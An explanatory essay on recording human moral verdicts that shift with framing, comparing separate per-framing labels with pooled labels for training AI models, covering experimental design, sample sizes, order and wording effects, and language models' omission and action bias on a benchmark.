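# Recording moral verdicts that change with framing: a separate label for each framing, or one pooled label

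## Verdicts that depend on framing, and two ways to record them

A framing effect is a change in people's judgment of a case caused by how the case is described, while the facts stay the same. Psychologists have documented such effects for more than forty years, in moral judgments as well as in choices about money. When people approve of an act under one description and reject it under another, anyone collecting human moral verdicts to train an AI model has to decide whether to record a separate figure for each description or a single average over all of them.

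The best-known example is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia were asked to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although both groups had the same choice, since saving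 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

Tversky and Kahneman were interested in attitudes to risk, but their problem also asks for a moral judgment. As Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) point out in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, the respondent has to decide on the best course of action when other people's lives are at stake. They put similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The wording influenced the philosophers no less than the others. Telling people to reflect and to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the specific issue. A dataset builder therefore cannot count on better judges to remove it.

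The 50-point gap of 1981 is a clear example of a framing effect, but it is larger than a builder should expect. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reviews the replications. A joint effort by 36 teams found an effect roughly 53% to 67% of the original size. Gaines's own version, about coronavirus rules, produced a gap of only about five points, which was not statistically significant. Most other replications from 2020 found a clear effect, though none as large as the original. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* gives 66% and 37% for respondents in 42 countries. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings of many kinds of moral scenarios. When separate groups read the two wordings, the average difference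 was half a standard deviation, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### The same answers, recorded twice

To store the disease problem, a builder first has to treat "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" as descriptions of one option, so that both groups' answers count as choices for or against the same sure programme. DeKay (2026) notes in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that each phrase leaves part of the outcome unstated, and one can dispute whether that matters morally. The builder can then keep both 0.72 and 0.22, each tied to its wording, or average them with equal weight and keep 0.47.

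Now take an invented case in which 47% of people choose the sure option whichever wording they read.

| Case | Share choosing the sure option, "saved" wording | Share choosing the sure option, "die" wording | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem (1981) | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Invented case | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The two cases have identical averages. In the invented case, people disagree with one another, perhaps because some dislike gambling with lives and others cannot accept deaths that are certain, but the wording doesn't change how many people take each side. In the disease problem, people also disagree within each group, but the wording explains much of the split. Someone who saw only the last column would think the two cases were the same kind of controversy.

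### Frames other than wording

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "decision frame" for a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. That conception depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms and habits. A dataset can store what the judge read but not the judge's conception of it, so for labelling, a frame is the wording, order or point of view in which someone presents a case to a judge, as distinct from the facts of the case. Changing the number of people in danger from five to fifteen changes the facts, and McDonald and colleagues excluded studies of that sort from their count. A bad smell in the room may also sway a judge, but it isn't part of the frame because it isn't part of how the case is presented.

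The order in which people judge cases can change their verdicts. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) asked 199 people in England and Wales to act as judge on two applications to a court. In one, a patient with multiple sclerosis wanted to end his life on hospital premises so that his organs could go to two people who would otherwise die. The other was the same request from a patient with long-term depression. Of the 98 participants who saw the multiple sclerosis application first, 61 (62%) granted it. The other 101 read the same text after ruling on the depression application, which most of them refused, and only 39 (39%) granted it. Order affected the depression application less, with 21% granting it when it came first and 9% when it came second.

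Moral psychologists have found this pattern in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) cites several studies in which people rate diverting the trolley as less permissible after judging a case where someone pushes a bystander into the trolley's path.

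The trolley problem also supplies the usual example of framing by point of view. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, argued that people judge an act differently when they are the ones who perform it. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog (2013), they gave the diversion case to undergraduates at Florida State University. Of the 43 students told that "you" were at the switch, 65% called the diversion permissible, compared with 90% of the 42 told that it was "John". However, Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a large study with a preregistered analysis. They concluded that the point-of-view effect is "probably a non-effect" in both groups, while disease-type wording produced the largest effect of the five. A builder can therefore record point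 of view as a kind of frame, but shouldn't assume that it changes verdicts.

### Notation

Let x stand for a case, f for a frame and v for a verdict. Then p(v | x, f) is the share of judges who give verdict v on case x when they read it in frame f. In the disease problem, p(sure | disease, "saved") = 0.72 and p(sure | disease, "die") = 0.22.

The shares of all the possible verdicts on one case in one frame make up a verdict distribution. A **frame-conditional label** is a verdict distribution that the builder stores separately for each frame of a case. A **pooled label** is one distribution for the whole case, which the builder gets by averaging over the frames:

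p(v | x) = Σ_f w_f · p(v | x, f)

The symbol Σ_f means "add up over all the frames". Each frame weight w_f is the share that frame f contributes. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. With two equally weighted frames, the disease problem gives 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.47. When judges choose among four verdicts instead of two, the formula applies to each verdict separately.

Every pooled label gives each framing a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Counting all the votes on a case together weights each framing by its share of the votes. With groups of 152 and 155, the weights are nearly equal. If nine out of ten judges had read the same wording, the pooled label would mostly reflect that wording.

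### Hard labels, soft labels and training

A model here is a program that takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible verdict. Its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the program processes a case from the dataset, a formula measures how far its probabilities are from the case's label, which is the target, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that distance. After many rounds across the dataset, the probabilities come close to the labels, and with luck the model also does well on cases that were not in the dataset.

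A hard label is a single verdict, usually the one most judges gave. In the invented case, 53% of judges prefer the gamble, so the hard label is "gamble" and doesn't record the other 47%. Training on it pushes the model towards complete confidence in that verdict. A soft label is a distribution over verdicts, here 0.47 for the sure option and 0.53 for the gamble, and training pushes the model towards those proportions.

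The usual scoring formula is cross-entropy. If p is the label and q the model's output, it is

H(p, q) = −Σ_v p(v) · log q(v)

and lower is better. For the soft label of the invented case, a model that gives the sure option a probability of 0.47 scores about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). One that gives it 0.10 scores about 1.14, and one that gives it 0.90 about 1.27. No output scores better than 0.47, because cross-entropy reaches its minimum exactly where q equals p. So whatever distribution the builder writes into the label is the answer that training rewards.

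Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three datasets with many judges per item, covering whether one sentence follows from another, politeness, and ambiguous photographs. Models trained on soft labels were on average 32% closer to the human distributions on a standard measure of distance, and at least about as accurate at predicting the majority answer. Singh and colleagues argue that where people have good grounds to disagree, their distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of a single right answer. This is a good argument against majority votes on contested moral cases, but it does not help with framing, because it applies to items with one distribution each and the disease problem has two, one for each framing.

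A builder can also store the individual votes without computing a distribution, but this may make little difference to what the model learns. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on hard labels, drawing one human vote at random for each picture at the start of every pass through the data. They prove that the expected score is the same as with the full soft label, and with plenty of votes per picture both methods reached about 87% accuracy. So training on a dataset that lists votes from several frames under one text of the case moves the model towards a pooled label, even if nobody meant to pool them.

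### What each record assumes

With frame-conditional labels, a model trained on the disease problem has two targets. If it meets both, it favours the sure programme when the user writes of lives saved and the gamble when the user writes of deaths. The builder has then let wording change the verdict, as a fact about the disease might. With the pooled label, the target is 0.47 under either wording. A model that meets it gives the same answer however the user words the question, and the builder has assumed that wording should not count. The drawback is that neither group of students produced that figure.

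The students' answers cannot settle which assumption is right, because they told Tversky and Kahneman which programme they favoured, not whether the wording should have influenced them. The right assumption may also vary from one frame to the next. For the court applications, Troop and Lagnado discuss the possibility that the depression case draws attention to something judges would want to consider in the multiple sclerosis case but would otherwise overlook. If so, the judges who saw the multiple sclerosis case second were better informed, and averaging their verdicts with the others' dilutes the better judgment. Another explanation is that people who have just refused one request refuse the next to look consistent, in which case there is no special reason to trust the lower figure. Troop and Lagnado found that neither explanation fitted all their results. In choosing between the two records,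 the builder is therefore partly making a moral decision on the model's behalf about when framing should matter.

People who build moral datasets seldom choose explicitly between separate and pooled labels, because the datasets usually present each case in one wording and don't record presentation order. Much of the material comes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers judge who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) draws 2,939 dilemmas from it, each in the poster's own words. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) turns the comments on each of 135 dilemmas into a set of verdict shares, which don't record what a commenter had read just before. Social-Chem-101, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, also draws on the forum, and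 *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the posts there as first-person queries, so the point of view is fixed as well.

In the notation above, such a dataset records p(v | x, f) for only one frame, the poster's own telling, and does not label that frame. The commenters were not asked to judge the same quarrel as the other party would have told it. Reading the dataset as people's verdict on the case therefore treats it as a pooled label that gives the poster's frame a weight of 1 and every other frame a weight of 0.

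## Collecting verdicts so that the effect of framing can be seen

If a dataset has only one unlabelled frame per case, a builder who wants to compare frames has to collect new verdicts. This takes five steps in a fixed order: writing the variants of each case, checking that the facts are the same in all of them, assigning frames to judges at random, logging the frame with every verdict, and asking some judges the identical question again. A mistake at any step can create a false framing effect or hide a real one, and averaging the verdicts later won't fix it.

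### Writing the variants and checking the facts

Two variants of a case should differ only in how they present it. McDonald and colleagues included an experiment in their meta-analysis only if its positive and negative wordings had the same expected value (such as the same average number of deaths), and two of the researchers had to agree on each decision. A builder can apply both rules when choosing pairs of variants.

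Matching the numbers in the two variants may not be enough to make them equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the two wordings describe different prospects, and it would be sensible to take the sure programme in one and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their own results, partly because the same words had a weaker effect when they came second. The builder can still guard against it with little effort by writing "exactly 200" and asking a few people who won't serve as judges how many die under each option. If their answers differ between the variants, the wording needs to be changed.

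*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for a harder kind of pair. It presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI models) of 218 moral dilemmas, each with two versions. In one, something will happen only if the decision-maker starts it, and in the other it will happen unless the decision-maker stops it. Both versions must contain the same people and the same two possible outcomes. Anyone who is about to act in one version must already be standing by in the other. That person may not be a boss or a commander, since a judge might then decline to interfere out of deference. A language model wrote the pairs under these rules and had to add a sentence to each pair naming the two outcomes and confirming that both versions used them.

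The question and the answer format also have to stay constant. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked people about 15 cases using one of four words ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy"), because they were concerned that researchers who use different words can't safely compare their results. In *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment*, Rybak found that switching between an odd and an even number of answer options can change whether people treat a difference between two cases as morally relevant.

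The type of task can matter even more. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 97 people, reported in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. They asked some participants which was more right, killing one person directly to save 100 or killing one indirectly to save five. These participants chose the direct killing in 60% of the pairs. Others filled in a missing number of lives to make the two acts equally right, and their answers implied a preference for the direct killing in 92% of the pairs. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar gap when people weighed a treatment's effectiveness against patients' quality of life. A builder who uses one task for the first frame and another for the second could easily mistake a difference between tasks for a framing effect.

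### Assigning frames and logging them

If students read the "saved" wording and nurses read the "die" wording, any difference in their verdicts might come from the wording or from the people. A computer should therefore pick the frame at random for each judge and each case, so that the two groups of readers differ only by chance. One judge can work through dozens of cases this way, reading each in a single frame. The order of the cases should also be random, since the previous case can influence the next verdict.

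Besides a label for the frame, the log should hold the exact text that the judge read, the position of the case in the session, the case before it, whether another case was on the same screen, the raw answer and a code for the judge. All of this takes little effort to record during collection, and most of it is impossible to reconstruct afterwards. A builder with a full log can compute a pooled label at any time.

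### One frame per judge, or all of them

In a between-subjects design, each judge sees a case in one frame, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each judge sees the case in every frame. McDonald and colleagues counted 86 articles on positive and negative wording that used the first design and only 19 that used the second.

The advantage of comparing groups is that judges don't know there is another version, so they have nothing to reconcile. But the builder can't tell from the result who would switch. If approval is ten points higher under one wording, perhaps ten judges in a hundred would change their verdict, all in the same direction, or perhaps thirty would change one way and twenty the other. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review for overlooking this. Its author subtracted one group's share from the other's and concluded that about 80% of moral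 intuitions do not change with framing.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that group comparisons alone cannot show how far framing affects moral judgments. They therefore tested four types of moral framing on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also wrote that all earlier work had compared separate groups, which seems inconsistent with the 19 articles in the meta-analysis of the same year, which Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored. Within-subjects evidence is scarcer than evidence from group comparisons, but some already existed.

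*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a later experiment in which 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In 62% of the pairs, the person's first answers to the two cases differed.

The main risk of showing judges both framings is that they tend to make their answers match, so a dataset built from those answers will understate the effect of framing on someone who sees only one version. When participants in the same experiment got a second chance to answer, they fully removed 38% of their inconsistencies if the two cases again appeared on separate screens and 52% if both appeared on one screen. Explicitly asking them to check their own consistency made no clear further difference.

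Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, observed the same tendency to give matching verdicts in two trolley cases. When people consider the cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley towards one bystander and disapprove of dropping a person into its path, though each act kills one and saves five. When people considered both together, more of them approved both acts or rejected both.

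Whether this spoils the data depends on what the builder wants. *Fallible but improvable* treats the revised answers as better judgments, since people had a chance to correct themselves. A builder who agrees may collect them deliberately, but should record them as verdicts from people who saw both versions, and keep them separate from answers to one version alone.

A builder who wants unreconciled answers from the same judge can reduce the risk of reconciliation by putting the two frames into separate sessions, with other cases in between. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used different stories, so that someone who read about a disease in terms of lives saved then read about a nuclear accident in terms of deaths, or the other way round. That did not fully work either, because second answers moved towards those that people typically gave to the opposite wording, as if the first frame were still influencing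 them. The best safeguard is to randomise which frame comes first. The first answers then form a between-subjects experiment inside the within-subjects one, and the builder can check whether the second answers show the same framing effect.

### Measuring the noise floor

People also change their verdicts when the question stays the same. A builder needs to know what share of people do this (the noise floor) before interpreting any count of judges who switched between frames.

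Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much people's verdicts change when they are asked again, using six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate whether the agent should do it, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", and asked again six to eight days later. The second time, they changed the characters' names, keeping gender, ethnicity and length the same, so that participants would be less likely to recognise the stories. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Overall, 49% of ratings moved by at least one point.

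These changes do not seem to result from reflection. People who had changed a rating in the first week were more likely than others to change it again in the second. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking or talking about them, and these participants made less than a fifth of the changes.

The 62% in *Fallible but improvable* is less striking next to these figures. It counts any difference on a six-point scale, and nearly half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's ratings differed even though the dilemmas were identical. The two studies used different cases, scales and time gaps, so we can't simply subtract 49 from 62. But attributing all 62% to the differences between the paired cases would be a mistake.

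A builder needs to measure how often judges reverse their verdict when the wording stays the same, using the same cases, scale and gap between questions as in the framing comparison. If 20% of judges reverse their verdict between two wordings and 14% reverse it between two readings of one wording, only the 6-point difference is evidence of framing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated that they needed at least 282 people to estimate a reversal rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. They recruited 461 to be safe, and 288 remained after dropouts and failed attention checks.

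Noise of this kind affects the verdict distributions much less. If as many judges switch from "should" to "should not" as switch the other way, the share giving each verdict stays the same, which is one reason group comparisons work.

### How large the effects are

In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis (49,564 participants in all), the average effect when separate groups see each framing is half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57. About 80% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the effects rather than sampling chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.3, so most lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. Some pairs of wordings probably have no effect, and others move verdicts by a full standard deviation. The original disease problem had a slightly larger effect than the other scenarios (0.55 against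 0.46), and effects were not significantly smaller where no lives were at stake.

On a yes/no question that divides people about evenly, half a standard deviation amounts to roughly 20 percentage points. The corrected figure of 0.22 standard deviations amounts to nine or ten points. The lower figure is safer for planning.

The within-subjects studies gave an average of 0.67, which is on a different scale from the between-subjects average. Researchers calculate the within-subjects figure from the spread in how much people's answers change between frames, and the between-subjects figure from the spread of the answers themselves. The difference between the two averages therefore does not mean that showing judges both frames increases the effect.

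The order of cases can affect verdicts as much as their wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about 1,400 academics to rate the switch case, in which someone diverts the trolley, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Putting the switch case first had a weaker effect on ratings of the other cases. Pushing averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, while dropping averaged 4.8 and 4.3.

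Order also changed how many people rated the cases the same. When the switch case came first, 24% of respondents gave it the same rating as pushing, and when it came second, 45% did. For dropping, the figures were 46% and 70%. Anyone who collected these verdicts in only one order would have got a confident answer to whether people see a moral difference between the two acts, but the other order would have given a quite different one.

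Showing two cases together can change which act people rate as worse. Landy and colleagues used six pairs of dilemmas. In each pair, one dilemma has a person kill someone directly and violently to save 100 people, and the other has a person kill someone indirectly to save five. The 305 participants rated how right or wrong the killing was, with higher numbers meaning more right.

| How participants saw the cases | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
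|---|---|---|
| Each case on its own | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Both cases on one page | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The gap of 1.19 in favour of indirect killing disappeared, and the order reversed by 0.09. The change between the two rows is statistically significant, but 0.09 is a tiny margin when the standard deviations are close to 3, so this experiment is better evidence that the preference vanished than that it reversed. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports the reversal across further experiments, including one in which the same people judged the cases both ways.

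The two killings differ in their facts, so raters don't have to rate them equally. But the rating of each act also depends on whether the other is shown with it, which should worry a builder.

### How many judges per frame

The number of judges depends on the smallest difference that the builder wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares approving under the two frames. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the "power" of the test), the number of judges needed for each frame is approximately

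n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For shares of 45% and 55%, the bracket is 0.2475 + 0.2475 = 0.495, and n = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. Two frames therefore need about 780 judges for a single case.

Because the squared difference is in the denominator, small effects require many more judges. Detecting a 20-point difference around 50% takes about 95 judges per frame, while a five-point difference takes nearly 1,600. Twelve per frame would have been enough for the 50-point gap found in 1981.

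A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each judge serves as their own comparison. If 20% of judges switch one way and 10% the other, the net difference is again ten points, and about 230 judges in total are enough to detect it. The drawback is that judges may make their answers to the two framings match.

Few builders can afford 780 judges for each of a thousand cases. With a more realistic 20 judges per frame, verdicts under two frames that have no effect will typically differ by about 16 points through chance, so frame-conditional labels based on these figures would largely record noise. Testing each case separately doesn't help much, because at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 of a thousand unaffected cases will appear to show an effect. It makes more sense to estimate the average effect of each type of framing over many cases, and to save large samples for the few cases where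 the difference matters most.

### Converting answers into outcomes

Another problem can arise between collecting the answers and averaging them, as a dilemma from the OMIT benchmark shows. A driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

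Answering "no" means that the deer goes on suffering in the action frame but dies quickly in the omission frame. Suppose that a hundred judges all want the deer put out of its misery, so they all answer yes in the action frame and no in the omission frame. The pooled raw answers are 50% yes, which makes the judges look evenly divided, and the two frames seem to produce opposite verdicts. In fact the judges agree and framing has had no effect. If they all answered no both times instead, the raw answers would look stable, even though everyone had chosen suffering in the action frame and a quick death in the omission frame.

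So before pooling anything, the builder has to convert each answer into the outcome it would bring about. The easiest time to do this is when writing the variants, by noting what yes and no lead to in each. For one judge and two frames there are four possible response profiles:

| Answer in action frame | Answer in omission frame | Outcomes chosen | Name in OMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly both times | Frame-consistent |
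| No | Yes | The deer goes on suffering both times | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | Suffering, then quick death | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Quick death, then suffering | Action bias |

The names in the last column reflect a judgment that a builder need not accept. Someone who believes that intervening requires a very strong reason could answer no both times on principle. One can also argue that whether the friend is already about to act is a fact of the case and not part of its framing. The log should therefore keep the raw answer next to the converted one.

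Lee and colleagues put the 218 dilemmas to eight language models, with each frame in a separate query. A model asked in this way can't see its other answer, so it has no opportunity to make the two match as people do. The results, in per cent of dilemmas, were:

| Model | No in both frames (omission bias) | Yes in both frames (action bias) | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
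| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Average | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |

The last column combines the two consistent profiles, so it doesn't show which outcome a model favoured. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model gave two "no" answers less often. Gemini-2.0-flash has the lowest rate of omission bias but by far the highest rate of action bias. A researcher who measured only omission bias would have ranked it least affected by framing, although it is third on consistency.

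These are mostly small or older models, and the dilemmas are not typical. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and kept those on which a language model, playing five kinds of moral philosopher in turn, favoured opposite outcomes. In random samples from all 657, the average rate of omission bias was about 17% rather than 30%. On the selected dilemmas, five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates of 6% to 25%.

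The profiles shifted again when the questions were asked differently. When the eight models had to reason step by step before answering, omission bias fell from 30% to 14% on average, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%, so part of the apparent improvement was a shift to the opposite error. In another condition, each model gave a tentative answer, imagined the version with the default reversed, and then answered the original question. People tend to become more consistent when they see two versions together, but all eight models became less consistent, and the average share of dilemmas with the same outcome in both frames fell from 64% to 42%.

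## What pooling discards and what each record lets one recover

A builder can store the verdicts on a case as response profiles, frame-conditional labels or a pooled label, in order of decreasing detail. Response profiles give the share of judges with each combination of answers, for example the share who choose the sure programme when they read of lives saved and the gamble when they read of deaths. Frame-conditional labels don't link the answers of individual judges, and a pooled label doesn't separate the wordings either. When there are only two possible verdicts, the builder has to store this many separate figures per case:

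| Record | Two frames | Five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled label | 1 | 1 |
| Frame-conditional labels | 2 | 5 |
| Response profiles | 3 | 31 |

(Two frames allow four profiles, but the shares sum to 1, so the fourth follows from the other three.)

The pooled label can be calculated from the profiles. The share choosing the sure programme under the "saved" wording is the share who choose it under both wordings plus the share who choose it under "saved" only. Averaging the shares for the two wordings gives the pooled label. But judges who see both wordings tend to make their answers match, so adding up their profiles may not give the same shares as asking a separate group about each wording.

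Nobody can reverse these steps. With equal weights, 0.47 is the average of 0.72 and 0.22, but also of 0.94 and 0, and of every other pair that adds up to 0.94. Likewise, many different sets of profiles could produce 0.72 and 0.22.

A builder with two pooled labels for the same case can sometimes recover the separate label for each wording, provided somebody recorded what share of the judges saw each one. Suppose one dataset gave each wording to half its judges and has a pooled label of 0.47, while another gave "saved" to 90% of its judges and has 0.67. If the judges are otherwise alike, the label must be 0.72 for "saved" and 0.22 for the other wording.

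Like any soft label, a pooled label keeps some of the disagreement among judges. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, mentions obtaining soft labels by counting votes or by asking each person for probabilities. Neither method solves the problem of framing, because a judge who has read only one wording will report a reaction to that wording.

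### Measuring the loss

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome, here the verdict of a judge picked at random. The formula is

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) · log₂ p(v)

This is the cross-entropy of the label with itself, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

The pooled label for the disease problem has an entropy of −0.47 × log₂ 0.47 − 0.53 × log₂ 0.53 = 0.997 bits, almost the same as a coin toss. The entropy is 0.855 bits for the "saved" wording alone and 0.760 for the "die" wording, an average of 0.808. The difference between the pooled entropy and this average, 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between frame and verdict, or how much knowing the frame reduces uncertainty about the verdict. It is also the extra training loss, in bits, for a model that has to give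 one answer under both wordings.

Someone guessing each respondent's choice from the pooled label alone should always guess "gamble", and will be right 53% of the time. Someone who also knows the wording should guess "sure" for "saved" and "gamble" for "die", and will be right 75% of the time.

The pooled label does not show how large the loss is. The four cases below, of which only the first is real, all have the same pooled label, 0.47, and the same pooled entropy, 0.997 bits.

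| Share choosing the sure option, "saved" | Share choosing the sure option, "die" | Average entropy of the two labels (bits) | Information in the frame (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.808 | 0.19 |
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.997 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.164 | 0.83 |

The ten-point gap in the third row is close to the average effect that McDonald and colleagues found after correcting for publication bias. It is a fifth as large as the gap in the disease problem but carries only about a twenty-sixth as much information, because information grows roughly with the square of the gap. By this measure, pooling discards very little in a typical case. But bits don't measure moral importance. A gap between 0.45 and 0.55 also amounts to about 0.007 bits, even though the majority verdict changes with the wording.

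The figure also depends on the frame weights. If 90% of judges had read the "saved" wording, the frame would carry only 0.07 bits, because a reader of the record could usually guess which wording a judge had seen.

### Choices with the frame left out

Economists have studied what an observer loses by not recording the frame. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a choice situation by the set A of available options and the frame f. Their extended choice function gives the option a person picks for each combination of A and f. They also consider an observer who sees the choices and knows that framing affects them, but doesn't know which frame applied each time. This observer can only list the options the person picks from A under at least one frame.

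In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, that list "carries no information about decision making". The frame is the number of advertisements for each option, and the person multiplies this number by the option's fixed weight and picks the option with the highest product. Suppose tea has a weight of 3 and coffee a weight of 1. With equal advertising the person picks tea, but with four advertisements for coffee and one for tea, the person picks coffee, by 4 to 3. Enough advertising can get any option chosen, so the observer's list always contains every available option. An observer who had also counted the advertisements would have noticed that the person switches once coffee has more than three times as many as tea, and could have worked out the ratio of the weights.

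Another example is a person who ranks three options, x above y above z, and picks the best one available when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad mood. Offered all three, they sometimes pick x and sometimes z, but never y. Offered only x and y, or only y and z, they sometimes pick y. No single ranking produces that pattern, even if it allows ties. Two simple rules explain all of the choices, but someone who didn't know about the moods might conclude that the choices made no sense.

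Leaving out the frame can also make it impossible to tell a preference from a habit of attention. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who picks their favourite among the first few options that come to mind, where the frame is the number of options considered. Across all frames, an option is missing from the observer's list only if another option both comes to mind earlier and is better liked. The order of attention and the order of preference therefore affect the list in exactly the same way. Similarly, in a moral dataset with unlabelled frames, a verdict may be common because judges support it or because the usual wording brings it to mind.

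Unlike these lists, a pooled label also records how often people give each verdict. But the frequencies depend on the mix of frames as well as on the people. If coffee has more than three times the advertising on 30% of days, the tea drinker above will pick coffee on 30% of days. A new advertising schedule would change that figure even if the person stayed the same.

### How many judges switch

Frame-conditional labels solve this problem, but they don't show how many judges change their verdict with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions of the disease problem to separate groups, so they couldn't see whether any one person would switch, but their results do set limits on how many people would have switched.

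Let a be the share of judges who would choose the sure programme under both wordings. Since 72% choose it under "saved", a share of 0.72 − a choose it under that wording only. Likewise, 0.22 − a choose it under "die" only. The rest, 0.06 + a, choose the gamble both times. The share who switch is therefore

(0.72 − a) + (0.22 − a) = 0.94 − 2a

No share can be negative, so a must lie between 0 and 0.22. If a is 0.22, 50% of judges switch, and if a is 0, 94% do.

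| Response profile | Fewest switchers | Answers unrelated | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme under both wordings | 22% | 16% | 0% |
| Sure under "saved", gamble under "die" | 50% | 56% | 72% |
| Gamble under "saved", sure under "die" | 0% | 6% | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 22% | 6% |
| Total who switch | 50% | 62% | 94% |

The middle column shows the result if a judge's answers to the two wordings are unrelated. All three populations produce the same frame-conditional labels, 0.72 and 0.22. The calculation treats these shares as exact, but with about 150 students in each group, the lower limit has a margin of sampling error of roughly ten points either way.

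If the shares under two wordings are p₁ and p₂, the proportion of people who switch is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 2 − p₁ − p₂. In the invented case with 0.47 under both wordings, anywhere from 0% to 94% could switch. The averages can therefore be identical even if nearly everyone's verdict depends on the wording, as long as equal numbers switch each way.

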